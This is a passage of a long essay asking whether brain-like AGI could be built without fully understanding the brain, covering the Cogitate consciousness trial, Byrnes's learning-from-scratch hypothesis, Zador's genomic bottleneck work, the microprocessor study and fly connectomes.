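Scientists are not about to settle on a theory of consciousness, which weakens the case for delaying AGI design until they do. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. Much of the evidence for these theories is hard to trust, because researchers tend to test their own theories in ways that favor those theories. Mudrik (2025) cites a study in which an experiment's methods were enough to predict which theory it would support, without knowing its results.

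The Cogitate Consortium got rival theorists to agree on a test beforehand. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports how the two prominent theories compared. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters measure this with a quantity called phi and expect it to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

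The trial had 256 participants. fMRI scanners tracked blood flow in the brains of 120, and another 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked for a few targets. The pictures were easy to see, so a faint image could not explain a failed prediction. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data, using criteria for success and failure that the group had registered in advance.

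The first prediction was about where the brain holds what a person sees. Using data from the implanted electrodes, a program could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70% from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. This was consistent with both theories. Data from the back of the cortex also let the program tell which way a face was pointing, but prefrontal data did not, and no method found the identity of a particular face or object in the prefrontal cortex. This is awkward for workspace theory, since the participants could plainly see which way a face was pointing and which face or object it was.

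The theories also differed over what happens while a picture stays on the screen. IIT's supporters expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the picture. It did at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to pass, but information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second. Workspace theorists expected one ignition when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the main analysis. A looser search found one that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second ignition the most serious problem for workspace theory, because the same analysis did find both responses in visual areas.

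The last prediction was about which brain regions would synchronise. IIT's supporters predicted lasting, fast synchrony between the early visual areas and the regions that recognise faces and objects. The observed synchrony was brief and slow, which is the most direct challenge to IIT, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. Workspace theorists had predicted a link to the prefrontal cortex, which showed up on a second, exploratory measure but not on the planned one.

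The dispute began before the paper was published. According to The New York Times (2025), the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, one of the journal's referees, doubted in 2023 that the project tested the theories "in a meaningful way". He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 people, that called IIT pseudoscience, partly because the theory might imply that plants are slightly conscious. IIT's founder, Giulio Tononi, and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

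*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a defense of workspace theory, points out that several of the theory's predictions came true, including the first ignition. It also argues that an experiment in which people see every picture can't test the theory's main claim, which is about the difference between seeing something and missing it. That is a fair criticism of the trial, but it doesn't explain why the prefrontal cortex seemed to lack details that people were conscious of. Other critics, such as the psychologist Joel Snyder, said that several rival theories could have produced the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* also argues that the main lesson is about the measurements.

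In 1998, the philosopher David Chalmers bet the neuroscientist Christof Koch that science would not soon find the seat of consciousness in the brain. Chalmers won, as Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* recounts. Research continues, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

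The critics are right that the field is unsettled, but even a clear winner would have given AGI builders little guidance. Because the theories' mathematical cores are too hard to test directly, the trial tested where and when things happen in human brains. Such findings are hard to apply to a program, which has no prefrontal cortex. If IIT had won, that would have suggested that consciousness depends on a machine's physical wiring, and that a network in which signals only travel forwards has none, however clever its answers. If workspace theory had lost outright, a builder could still have included a shared workspace because it helped the machine plan.

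### From "unsettled" to "impossible"

Byrnes replies to the philosophical argument by saying that people can specify intelligence by what a system does. His case for expecting AGI doesn't depend on whether it would be conscious. If hormones or a body turned out to matter, programmers could add virtual versions. A virtual hormone could be a number that rises under threat and makes the program learn faster or take fewer risks.

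This seems right, and it changes what the nitric oxide example shows. A builder who cares about ability can leave out the gas, test whether the machine learns worse, and add a substitute if it does. That could take years, but it doesn't require a theory of what thought really is.

Seth, who is highly sceptical about conscious AI, largely agrees about intelligence. He writes that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is mostly a matter of doing. Galois similarly concedes that AGI might come from designs that look very little like a brain, just as the first car makers probably didn't focus on horse physiology.

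This reply is limited because a test of success, such as whether a machine can run a shop, doesn't tell anyone how to build the machine. Brain-like AGI, by Byrnes's definition, has to do intelligent things for the same underlying reasons as the brain, so its builders need to find out what those reasons are. But they would be looking for an algorithm that explains an ability, which is a scientific problem whose difficulty depends on the state of neuroscience.

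One open objection to the reply is that some of the brain's abilities might depend on processes that no computer can imitate well enough. Digital computers can only approximate continuous processes, and they can't follow chaotic ones exactly for long. Seth takes seriously the possibility that some biological forms of intelligence will always be impossible to simulate. But an approximation doesn't have to be perfect, since people think well enough despite the noise in their brains. To turn this objection into a case against AGI, a critic would have to name an ability and show that it is lost when the process behind it is only approximated. The more modest claim that the brain saves energy by using computations tied to its particular hardware affects only how much energy AGI would need.

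### The disputes that survive

Searle's question of whether the machine really understands Chinese also remains open, but the machine's performance doesn't depend on the answer. Nor does it depend on whether the machine's goals are truly its own. A program that pursues a goal can cause harm even if philosophers disagree about whether it wants anything.

Moral standing is a different question, because many philosophers think that anything conscious matters morally, and a conscious machine might suffer. Even if AGI doesn't have to be conscious, as Byrnes says, a brain-like one might be. Its reward function would mark some events as bad, as the brain's does with pain. Many functionalists would say that a builder who copied pain's role closely enough had created pain, and could then run it in thousands of copies. Seth would say that a program on ordinary chips felt nothing, though he thinks real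 artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains. The builder can't settle this by experiment, the way they could with nitric oxide, because there is no reliable test for consciousness in machines. Asking the machine wouldn't help much either, since a program can learn to talk about feelings from people who have them.

Seth thinks nobody should try to create conscious machines for their own sake. He advises people who want the useful abilities that go with consciousness to implement them in ways "sufficiently different" from the human case, to reduce the risk of creating consciousness by accident. Anyone building brain-like AGI would find that advice hard to follow, since they plan to get those abilities in much the way people do.

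## Why building brain-like AGI might not require understanding the brain

Finding the algorithm behind an ability means looking for it in the brain, which many neuroscientists expect to spend centuries studying. Byrnes doesn't dispute that estimate, but he thinks someone building brain-like AGI can skip most of what makes the brain hard to understand, and he gives three reasons.

One reason brain-like AGI might not require understanding the brain is that a learning algorithm is far simpler than the trained model it produces. For example, the code that trains a network to tell cats from dogs is far simpler than the trained network. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes likens understanding the brain well enough for AGI to knowing how to train such a network. He also expects the brain's own learning rule to be fairly simple, because people invented quantum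 mechanics, which resembles nothing their ancestors dealt with. A learner that relies on very general patterns, such as the fact that things are often made of smaller things, might eventually develop such a theory, but Byrnes can't see how a huge collection of special-purpose tricks would. This is an intuition, and even a simple rule can take a long time to find.

His second reason is that an algorithm can be much simpler than the machinery that carries it out, as he argued in 2020 in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in the lobster's digestive system. Researchers have mapped its connections and spent decades recording from it and modelling it, and they still can't fully explain how it works. But all it does is produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a single line of code.

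Byrnes therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a hundred-neuron worm. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident or might help in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and a biologist who wants to understand the complete design has to find out which. Someone who wants to build intelligence at least knows what to look for, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent a technology.

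The general claim in the 2020 post is that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why, and write code that does the same. That seems too broad, because nobody could write out by hand the procedure a trained network uses to recognise cats, which is why programmers leave that part to training. So the lobster argument works for the cortex if the cortex's basic job is to learn. If evolution has also filled the cortex with useful content, a builder would have to recover that content or get it some other way. Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. He can imagine an instinct that helped human ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in 499 others, with no tidy explanation of what it computes.

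The third reason is that a builder can leave out parts of the brain. Some people are born without a cerebellum, which normally takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but contains more than half of its neurons, and they can live independently and hold down a job. Researchers have distinguished 180 areas in the cortex, yet infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, so general intelligence presumably doesn't depend on every detail of that layout. The cerebellum cases are a little less conclusive than they sound, because a brain that develops without a cerebellum can adapt to its absence, and a design that omitted it might not adapt in the same way.

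### What fits in a genome

Genes put a limit on how much detail the brain's starting design can contain. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes

*Lost in translation*, an article on how much brains have in common, compares the amount of information in the human genome to what fits on a compact disc. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full list would take about 17,000 times more space than the genome has.

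A realistic list would be much longer, because it would have to record where each connection goes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador works this out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Picking one target out of 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 37, so the whole list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair described only the brain. The genome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, has ample room to specify its wiring. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table that marks every possible connection as present or absent has 302 × 302 entries, or about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits. Its wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next.

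The human genome therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one, so it must contain rules for growing them. The calculation doesn't show that these rules are short or easy to find. As program text with fifty characters to a line, 750 megabytes would run to 15 million lines. Even a very short rule can be hard to carry out. Zador's example, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", takes an enormous amount of computing.

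The calculation also doesn't show that experience fills in whatever the genes leave out, because a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can wire up a network of any size without learning. Zador and Byrnes both argue from the limited size of the genome but draw nearly opposite conclusions.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes concludes that most of the brain learns from scratch, meaning that a region's outputs help the animal no more often than random outputs would until the region has learned something. He compares such a region to a memory system, which is very useful but starts out empty.

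His definition allows for a lot of inherited design. The cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still qualify, although Byrnes doubts that it does. Instincts can also develop through learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. A part of the brain that learned from scratch could discover how to sing it by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with much the same song.

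In his third post, *Two subsystems* (2022), Byrnes calls the cortex, striatum and cerebellum the Learning Subsystem, and the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. He compares the Steering Subsystem to tax software, in which somebody has to write separate instructions for California and Texas because no general principle would produce them. The brain's equivalents include getting goosebumps when cold, and feeling hungry, growing more slowly and finding food more rewarding when short of food. Experience can alter some of these circuits. For example, mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive, but Byrnes sees this as a counter going up rather than a learning algorithm.

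The division explains why the brain processes vision twice. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird of prey. On Byrnes's hypothesis, genes could not have attached that response to the visual cortex. The cortex develops its own way of representing what the animal sees, so which of its cells will represent an expanding shape can't be predicted. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs its own, cruder visual system, and it has one in the superior colliculus, at the top of the brainstem.

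The Steering Subsystem also contains the reward function, which Byrnes thinks is how similar kinds of cortex can lead squirrels to bury nuts and people to seek status. He thinks nobler motives come from the Steering Subsystem too. As evidence, he notes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that researchers have been as successful at finding small groups of cells for parenting in the rodent hypothalamus as for aggression.

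A builder would need some sort of Steering Subsystem, but perhaps only a small one. Byrnes guesses that it would include curiosity, a tendency to pay attention to people and language, and some signals that help to set up the learning. It could leave out hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts. High-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, and nobody doubts that they are intelligent. (This is also a large part of why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be dangerous.)

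### Byrnes's evidence

*"Learning from scratch" in the brain* offers four lines of evidence. Byrnes relies most on his own experience of using the hypothesis, which should be the least persuasive of the four to other people. For years he has assumed that the hypothesis is true while trying to explain a wide range of findings in neuroscience and psychology. He says a false assumption would have quickly led him to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations that he considers elegant. However, he chose the findings and judged the explanations himself, and a clever person can often explain known results from a wrong premise. A successful prediction about an experiment that nobody had yet run, such as a prediction about the light in Kamin's procedure, would be stronger evidence.

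Newborns provide a better test, because if the cortex starts out useless, whatever a newborn does well must come from the Steering Subsystem or from learning in the womb. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond.

Byrnes would expect that, but the behaviour of newborns is notoriously hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may do it whenever something interests them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) mentions evidence that humans recognise face-like shapes in the womb, before they have ever seen a face. Byrnes can attribute that to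 the brainstem. To refute him, someone would have to show that the cortex produces a useful behaviour it hasn't learned.

The third line of evidence is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. In adults, different areas of cortex deal with vision, sound, movement, language and planning. If they all run one algorithm, they came to differ by learning from different inputs, such as signals from the eyes or the ears. Similarly, engineers can train the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to produce text, images, music or robot movements.

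Byrnes's case for uniformity comes partly from anatomy. Some areas of the cortex have three layers of cells and others have six, with a fairly smooth gradation between them. This gradation is easier to explain if the areas run the same learning algorithm with different settings, because a programmer can change an algorithm's settings gradually while it keeps working, but couldn't gradually turn a sorting program into one that solves logic puzzles and have it be useful at every step. Few people believe in complete uniformity. One reader objected to Byrnes's post by pointing to regional differences in thickness and development. Byrnes agrees that these differences are real but regards them as different settings of the same algorithm.

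It seems possible to accept cortical uniformity and reject learning from scratch, though Byrnes says he can't see how anyone could. Two transformers can run identical code but start from different weights, one already good at text and the other at music. Evolution might similarly have given each area of the cortex the same algorithm but different initial abilities.

Recent surveys of cell types fit the idea of two subsystems. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases of the mouse brain that sort neurons by which genes are active in them. Neurons vary most in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types in huge numbers. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for his. The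 atlases are better evidence because the scientists who made them, including Chen and Macosko, set out to catalogue cell types, not to test Byrnes's idea. But the atlases don't show how neurons connect, and a region with few types of neuron could still inherit elaborate wiring.

Byrnes's last line of evidence involves tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in a great many combinations and so give later cells more patterns to work with. In simplified form, the output of a later cell is

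y = w · φ(Rx)

Here x is the set of incoming signals, R is the mixing, φ is a nonlinear step such as dropping the weak results, and w is the set of connection strengths that can change with experience. Byrnes thinks R is random on a small scale, meaning that chance determines which nearby inputs each granule cell connects to. If so, R differs from one animal to the next, and a w that suits one animal is useless to another. Genes therefore can't supply a good w, and each animal has to learn its own.

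Byrnes notes that the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, far too many for the genome to wire up individually, and that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. The argument is clever because it explains why evolution couldn't have provided a head start even if one would have helped. But it is most convincing for flies and for the cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks an AGI could do without.

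The reader who questioned uniformity doubted that this argument extends to the cortex. Neighbouring cells in its input layer tend to carry similar signals, so random connections among them would still deliver something predictable. The reader also pointed out that cells in an animal's visual cortex still respond to lines at particular angles even if its eyelids are kept shut from birth, which looks like inherited content. However, Byrnes suggests that the waves of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open might serve as practice data for the cortex.

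### The case for innate structure

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, which evolved to solve particular problems. Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, the card puzzle that Yudkowsky used to criticise the brain's design. Most people get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but they do much better when a rule of the same form is one that people might cheat on, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats, in addition to any general ability to reason.

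They also argue more generally that any set of experiences is compatible with countless patterns, and that a learner with no built-in preferences among them would never settle on the right one. Children hear a limited number of sentences, which could fit any number of grammars, yet those who grow up together end up speaking in much the same way. Pinker takes this as a sign that children start with part of the answer. Zador mentions a mathematical result behind this argument, that no learning algorithm does well on every possible kind of data.

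Byrnes replies that a learner can have strong built-in biases and still begin with no useful content. Convolutional networks, which many programs use to recognise images, are biased towards small local patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture, but their weights start out random and they recognise nothing until they are trained. Adults have had a lifetime of practice at catching cheats, so their skill doesn't show what they were born with.

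The reply works, but it weakens the case that brain-like AGI would be easy to build. Even if Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, a builder would still have an immense amount to discover if it needs thousands of specialised biases, such as one for grammar and another for faces. Byrnes says his argument doesn't depend on the cortex being uniform, but it would be a good deal weaker without that assumption.

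Zador starts from animals instead of people. Spiders hunt from birth, a colt can walk within hours, and a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months. He doubts that even a brilliant learning algorithm could achieve this so quickly, and concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. He also cites closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

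Evolution would favour abilities that are present at birth. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the two are otherwise alike, more members of the first species will survive, and they will breed sooner. Learning is useful when conditions change too fast for genetic change to keep up. For instance, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

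These examples are stronger evidence against the view that animals are blank slates than against Byrnes's view, since he already attributes a mouse's flight from a looming shape to the brainstem and could do the same with burrowing. He complains that Zador discusses learning as if the whole brain did it in the same way. The two agree more about the cortex than their slogans suggest. Zador takes seriously the idea that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and he calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

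Some of Zador's examples do involve the Learning Subsystem, in which Byrnes includes the hippocampus. A rat's hippocampus has "place cells" that become active when the rat is in a particular spot, and rat pups form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest. Zador thinks the tendency to make maps is innate and the maps are learned. Byrnes could agree and call the tendency a learning algorithm.

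### Passing a network through a small genome

Zador and his laboratory later tested whether a small genome could encode skills. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a large neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one to represent the genome. In the simplest version, each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The team could generate the whole large network by running the small one on every pair.

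They began by training the large network briefly on its task. Then they trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it could, used it to generate a new large network, and started again. For the simplest task they did this 500 times. The aim was to find a genome G that minimised

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the large network's error at "birth", before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

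| Task | Size of large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | about 1.4 million weights | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the connections that the small network had generated, the large network's accuracy before training fell to chance, which is 10% on each of these tasks. The skill therefore depended on how the connections were arranged. The large network also played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the start, even after about 3,500-fold compression.

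The innate skills didn't always carry over to new problems. A genome from the digits task didn't help networks recognise clothes, and they learned somewhat more slowly, as if they first had to forget the digits. A genome from the photographs helped networks read house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did. But when networks with that genome were trained on the photographs themselves, they started at a higher level and then improved no faster than networks that had started from random weights.

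The experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues is a counterexample to the argument that the cortex must learn from scratch because the genome is too small to hold any useful content for it. Real brains would need far more compression, on the order of several hundred thousand-fold, but the method should compress bigger networks more, because a label only has to be long enough to identify each neuron. Even a cortex of 10 billion neurons would need just 34 binary digits per label.

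It is much weaker evidence about what evolution has done. The team let the trained network reshape its own genome, as if parents passed on what they learned in life, and they acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. They also acknowledge that their simple model of natural selection, in which innate skill always wins, doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. The method also depends on every neuron having a precise label. If local wiring is as random as Byrnes believes, that kind of genome couldn't produce it.

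### The brain's training signals

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk article on the "sweet lesson" of neuroscience, thinks AI developers have substantially mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored which rewards or prediction targets to train networks on. He expects researchers to learn more from the brain about these training signals than about anything else.

Animals can't learn from their own deaths, so evolution couldn't rely on rewarding survival alone. It gave them many intermediate rewards, for things like play and exploration. Songbirds are one of the best-understood examples. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. As it practises, certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, respond according to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. This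 feedback stops when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

Signals like these might also explain abilities that look like inherited modules. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which an infant starts with little more than the ability to detect one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the infant learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then learn to tell where someone is looking. A psychologist who tested the infant afterwards might well conclude that it was born with both abilities.

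Marblestone largely supports Byrnes's picture, but under his proposal, brain-like AGI looks harder to build. Byrnes hopes that curiosity and an interest in people would be enough to get one started. If the cortex needs hundreds of specific signals to become competent, a builder would have to understand much more of the Steering Subsystem, where general principles help least. Marblestone thinks that working out the details would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. Engineers might be able to avoid some of that work by inventing their own training signals. Language models, for example, have gained many of their abilities by learning to predict the next word of a text, a training signal that no animal evolved.

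### What would settle the dispute

Byrnes makes the fairly risky prediction that a mouse whose cortex was silenced at birth should lose no useful behaviour that it hadn't already had a chance to learn. Zador's examples suggest a follow-up experiment on deer mice, to find out which part of the brain makes one species dig longer burrows than another. An answer in the hypothalamus or brainstem would fit Byrnes's view, while unlearned instructions for digging in the cortex would seriously undermine it.

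Researchers could run another test in the visual cortex. Keeping an animal's eyes shut isn't enough, because waves of activity in the retina would still give the cortex patterns to learn from. Researchers would have to block those waves and any other patterned activity the cortex could learn from, then look for cells that respond to lines at particular angles. If the cells still appeared in the usual arrangement, the cortex would have inherited some content. If they didn't, that would be evidence for learning, although the researchers would need to rule out having simply damaged normal growth.

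Detailed wiring maps of the cortex in genetically identical newborn mice could test the argument from randomness. If the mice have the same fine connections before experience could have produced them, then the genome encodes those connections in something like the compressed form Zador proposes. If only the broad layout matches and the connections vary at random from cell to cell, inherited skills would be much harder to store there.

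Researchers can also raise artificial animals alongside real ones. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) argues for this approach. Most artificial networks passively take in data their programmers choose, so comparing them with animals that move around and explore is unfair. A fairer test would give a network with random initial weights a simulated body and the same surroundings as a newborn animal, and see whether it develops the same abilities in the same time. If it does, that would show that a learner doesn't need inherited content for those abilities. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might just have the wrong learning rule or rewards.

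Whether Zador is right about the cortex may not matter much to someone who wants to build AGI. The reader who argued with Byrnes about it eventually conceded that whatever evolution put there probably isn't strictly necessary, and that a program starting from scratch could reach a similar state with somewhat more training. The builder would then need to know whether the extra training is something minor, like another year of simulated childhood, or requires repeating a large part of evolution.

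## How much neuroscience can explain so far

To copy how the brain learns, researchers first have to understand it. Neuroscientists map connections, damage parts of the brain to see what an animal can no longer do, and record from cells while the animal is active. They can rarely check whether these methods lead to the right explanation, because nobody has a complete explanation of any brain to compare against.

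### A test on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around this problem by trying the methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This processor ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. A computer could use this map to simulate the chip well enough to run old video games, and record the state of every switch at every moment.

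An engineering student can explain how a microprocessor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and goes on to the next. The instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers, which the chip does with a circuit called an adder. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether a neuroscientist's methods would produce a similar description. In place of an animal's behaviours, they used the opening seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

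"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes damaging a chip that ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. Each test jammed one transistor in the "on" position and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, and none is specialised for a particular game. Some were necessary for only one or two games because the games need different circuits as they start up. A researcher who got the same result from a mouse might wrongly conclude that some of its cells were specialised for a single behaviour.

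Recording from single transistors was just as misleading. Neuroscientists often describe a cell by what it responds to, such as a line at a particular angle. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the dot the chip had most recently drawn on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. When they averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they got rhythms that looked a lot like brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

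They also tried Granger causality, a common method for inferring which brain regions influence which. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if the past activity of both regions predicts Y's future activity better than Y's past alone. The method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers.

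Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. One pattern tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading from or writing to memory. These are real and important signals, but they recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Nobody has such a list for the brain. Even with the list, the analysis did not reveal the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions.

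A brain differs from a processor in that it evolved, is slow and massively parallel, and can often work around damage. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other, but most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters had complete data. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* points out that the experiment was rigged, since the experimenters already knew the answer, but a test of this kind requires a known answer.

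A better objection is that the games were a poor choice of behaviour. The chip will run any program, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are stored outside it, so examining the transistors is a poor way to look for the game. A good experimenter would have made the chip repeat one operation, such as addition, and then damaged it. Jonas and Kording say much the same, and add that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that chips contain them.

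Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different doubt. Engineers understand a chip as a hierarchy in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and so on. Nobody knows whether the brain has such a neat hierarchy, or what its modules would be. If it doesn't, success in understanding the chip might not have told us much about the brain either. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* presents a more optimistic view of whether a hierarchy will work for brains, even though networks of neurons look nothing like networks of transistors.

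The study gives reason to doubt that neuroscientists can understand the brain just by collecting enough data, without a good guess about what to look for, though it doesn't prove that the brain is beyond their reach. This matters for brain-like AGI because the chip's basic cycle is the sort of short principle that Byrnes hopes to find in the brain, and the analysis missed it despite having a perfect recording.

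### What wiring maps have delivered

The chip study itself depended on a wiring map, without which there would have been no simulation. But Jonas and Kording also knew exactly what each transistor does with its inputs. For a neuron, a crude version of the same relationship is

rᵢ = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is how fast neuron i fires, rⱼ is how fast each neuron connected to it fires, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection (negative if it inhibits), and f turns the total input into an output. A connectome shows which w's are not zero. The number of synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, roughly indicates a connection's strength. The connectome alone doesn't show f, which can differ between cells, or how the w's change with experience.

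Biologists published a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, researchers still have no agreed working simulation of the animal, although models that combine the wiring with a simulated body can reproduce particular behaviours. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) attributes this to shortcomings in the data. Researchers have recorded and stimulated cells throughout the worm's nervous system, but the datasets are too small to show how all the neurons affect one another. They also come from different worms, so it is hard to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity or chemistry. The article argues that the tools to fix this now exist, because researchers can map and control the entire nervous system of so small an animal.

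This history is a fair warning about whole brain emulation. People often use it to argue that brain-like AGI is also far away, because anyone who can't simulate 302 neurons won't manage 86 billion. That argument is much weaker if Byrnes is right that a builder can ignore details of this kind.

Research on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published a map of an adult fly's brain. Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro ¿La copia serías tú?* puts the brain at about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. One laboratory had taken 21 million images for the map, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In September 2026 Neuroscience News reported a map of a fly's full central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, that traces the wiring from the senses to movement.

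Researchers have used the fly's wiring to predict what its neurons do. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model of the whole fly brain from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers fed a simulated taste of sugar into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread along the mapped connections. Each simulated neuron's firing rate depended on its inputs, the strengths of its connections, and whether those connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The simulated activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced one feeding behavior and one grooming behavior.

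Konrad Kording, who helped to run the chip study, describes another approach in *What I built, what shifted my priors, and why I'm optimistic*. A group at the Janelia research campus in Virginia started with a map of the wiring in the fly's visual system and added a hypothesis about what the circuit is for, such as detecting motion. They then used machine learning to adjust the properties that the map leaves out until the simulated circuit did that job. The finished model predicted how neurons of many types respond to what the fly sees, and it agreed with many earlier experiments.

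The Janelia group's work on motion detection is probably the best evidence that a wiring map can help to explain a brain. It also fits the lesson of the chip, because the group had a guess about the circuit's purpose before they began. Such a guess is easier to make for motion detection than for whatever in the brain lets a person run a shop.

No existing model amounts to an emulated fly, because none has everything the Asimov Press essay lists as the minimum for an emulation: the wiring, some cells other than neurons, chemical influences such as hormones, accurate activity, and connections that change with use. A lifelike film of a simulated fly would not be enough evidence of emulation. When programmers connect a brain model to a virtual body, the software that moves the legs may produce most of the walking. A critic could check this by shuffling the model's connections and seeing whether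 the fly still walks. A stricter test would check whether the model learns and forgets as real flies do.

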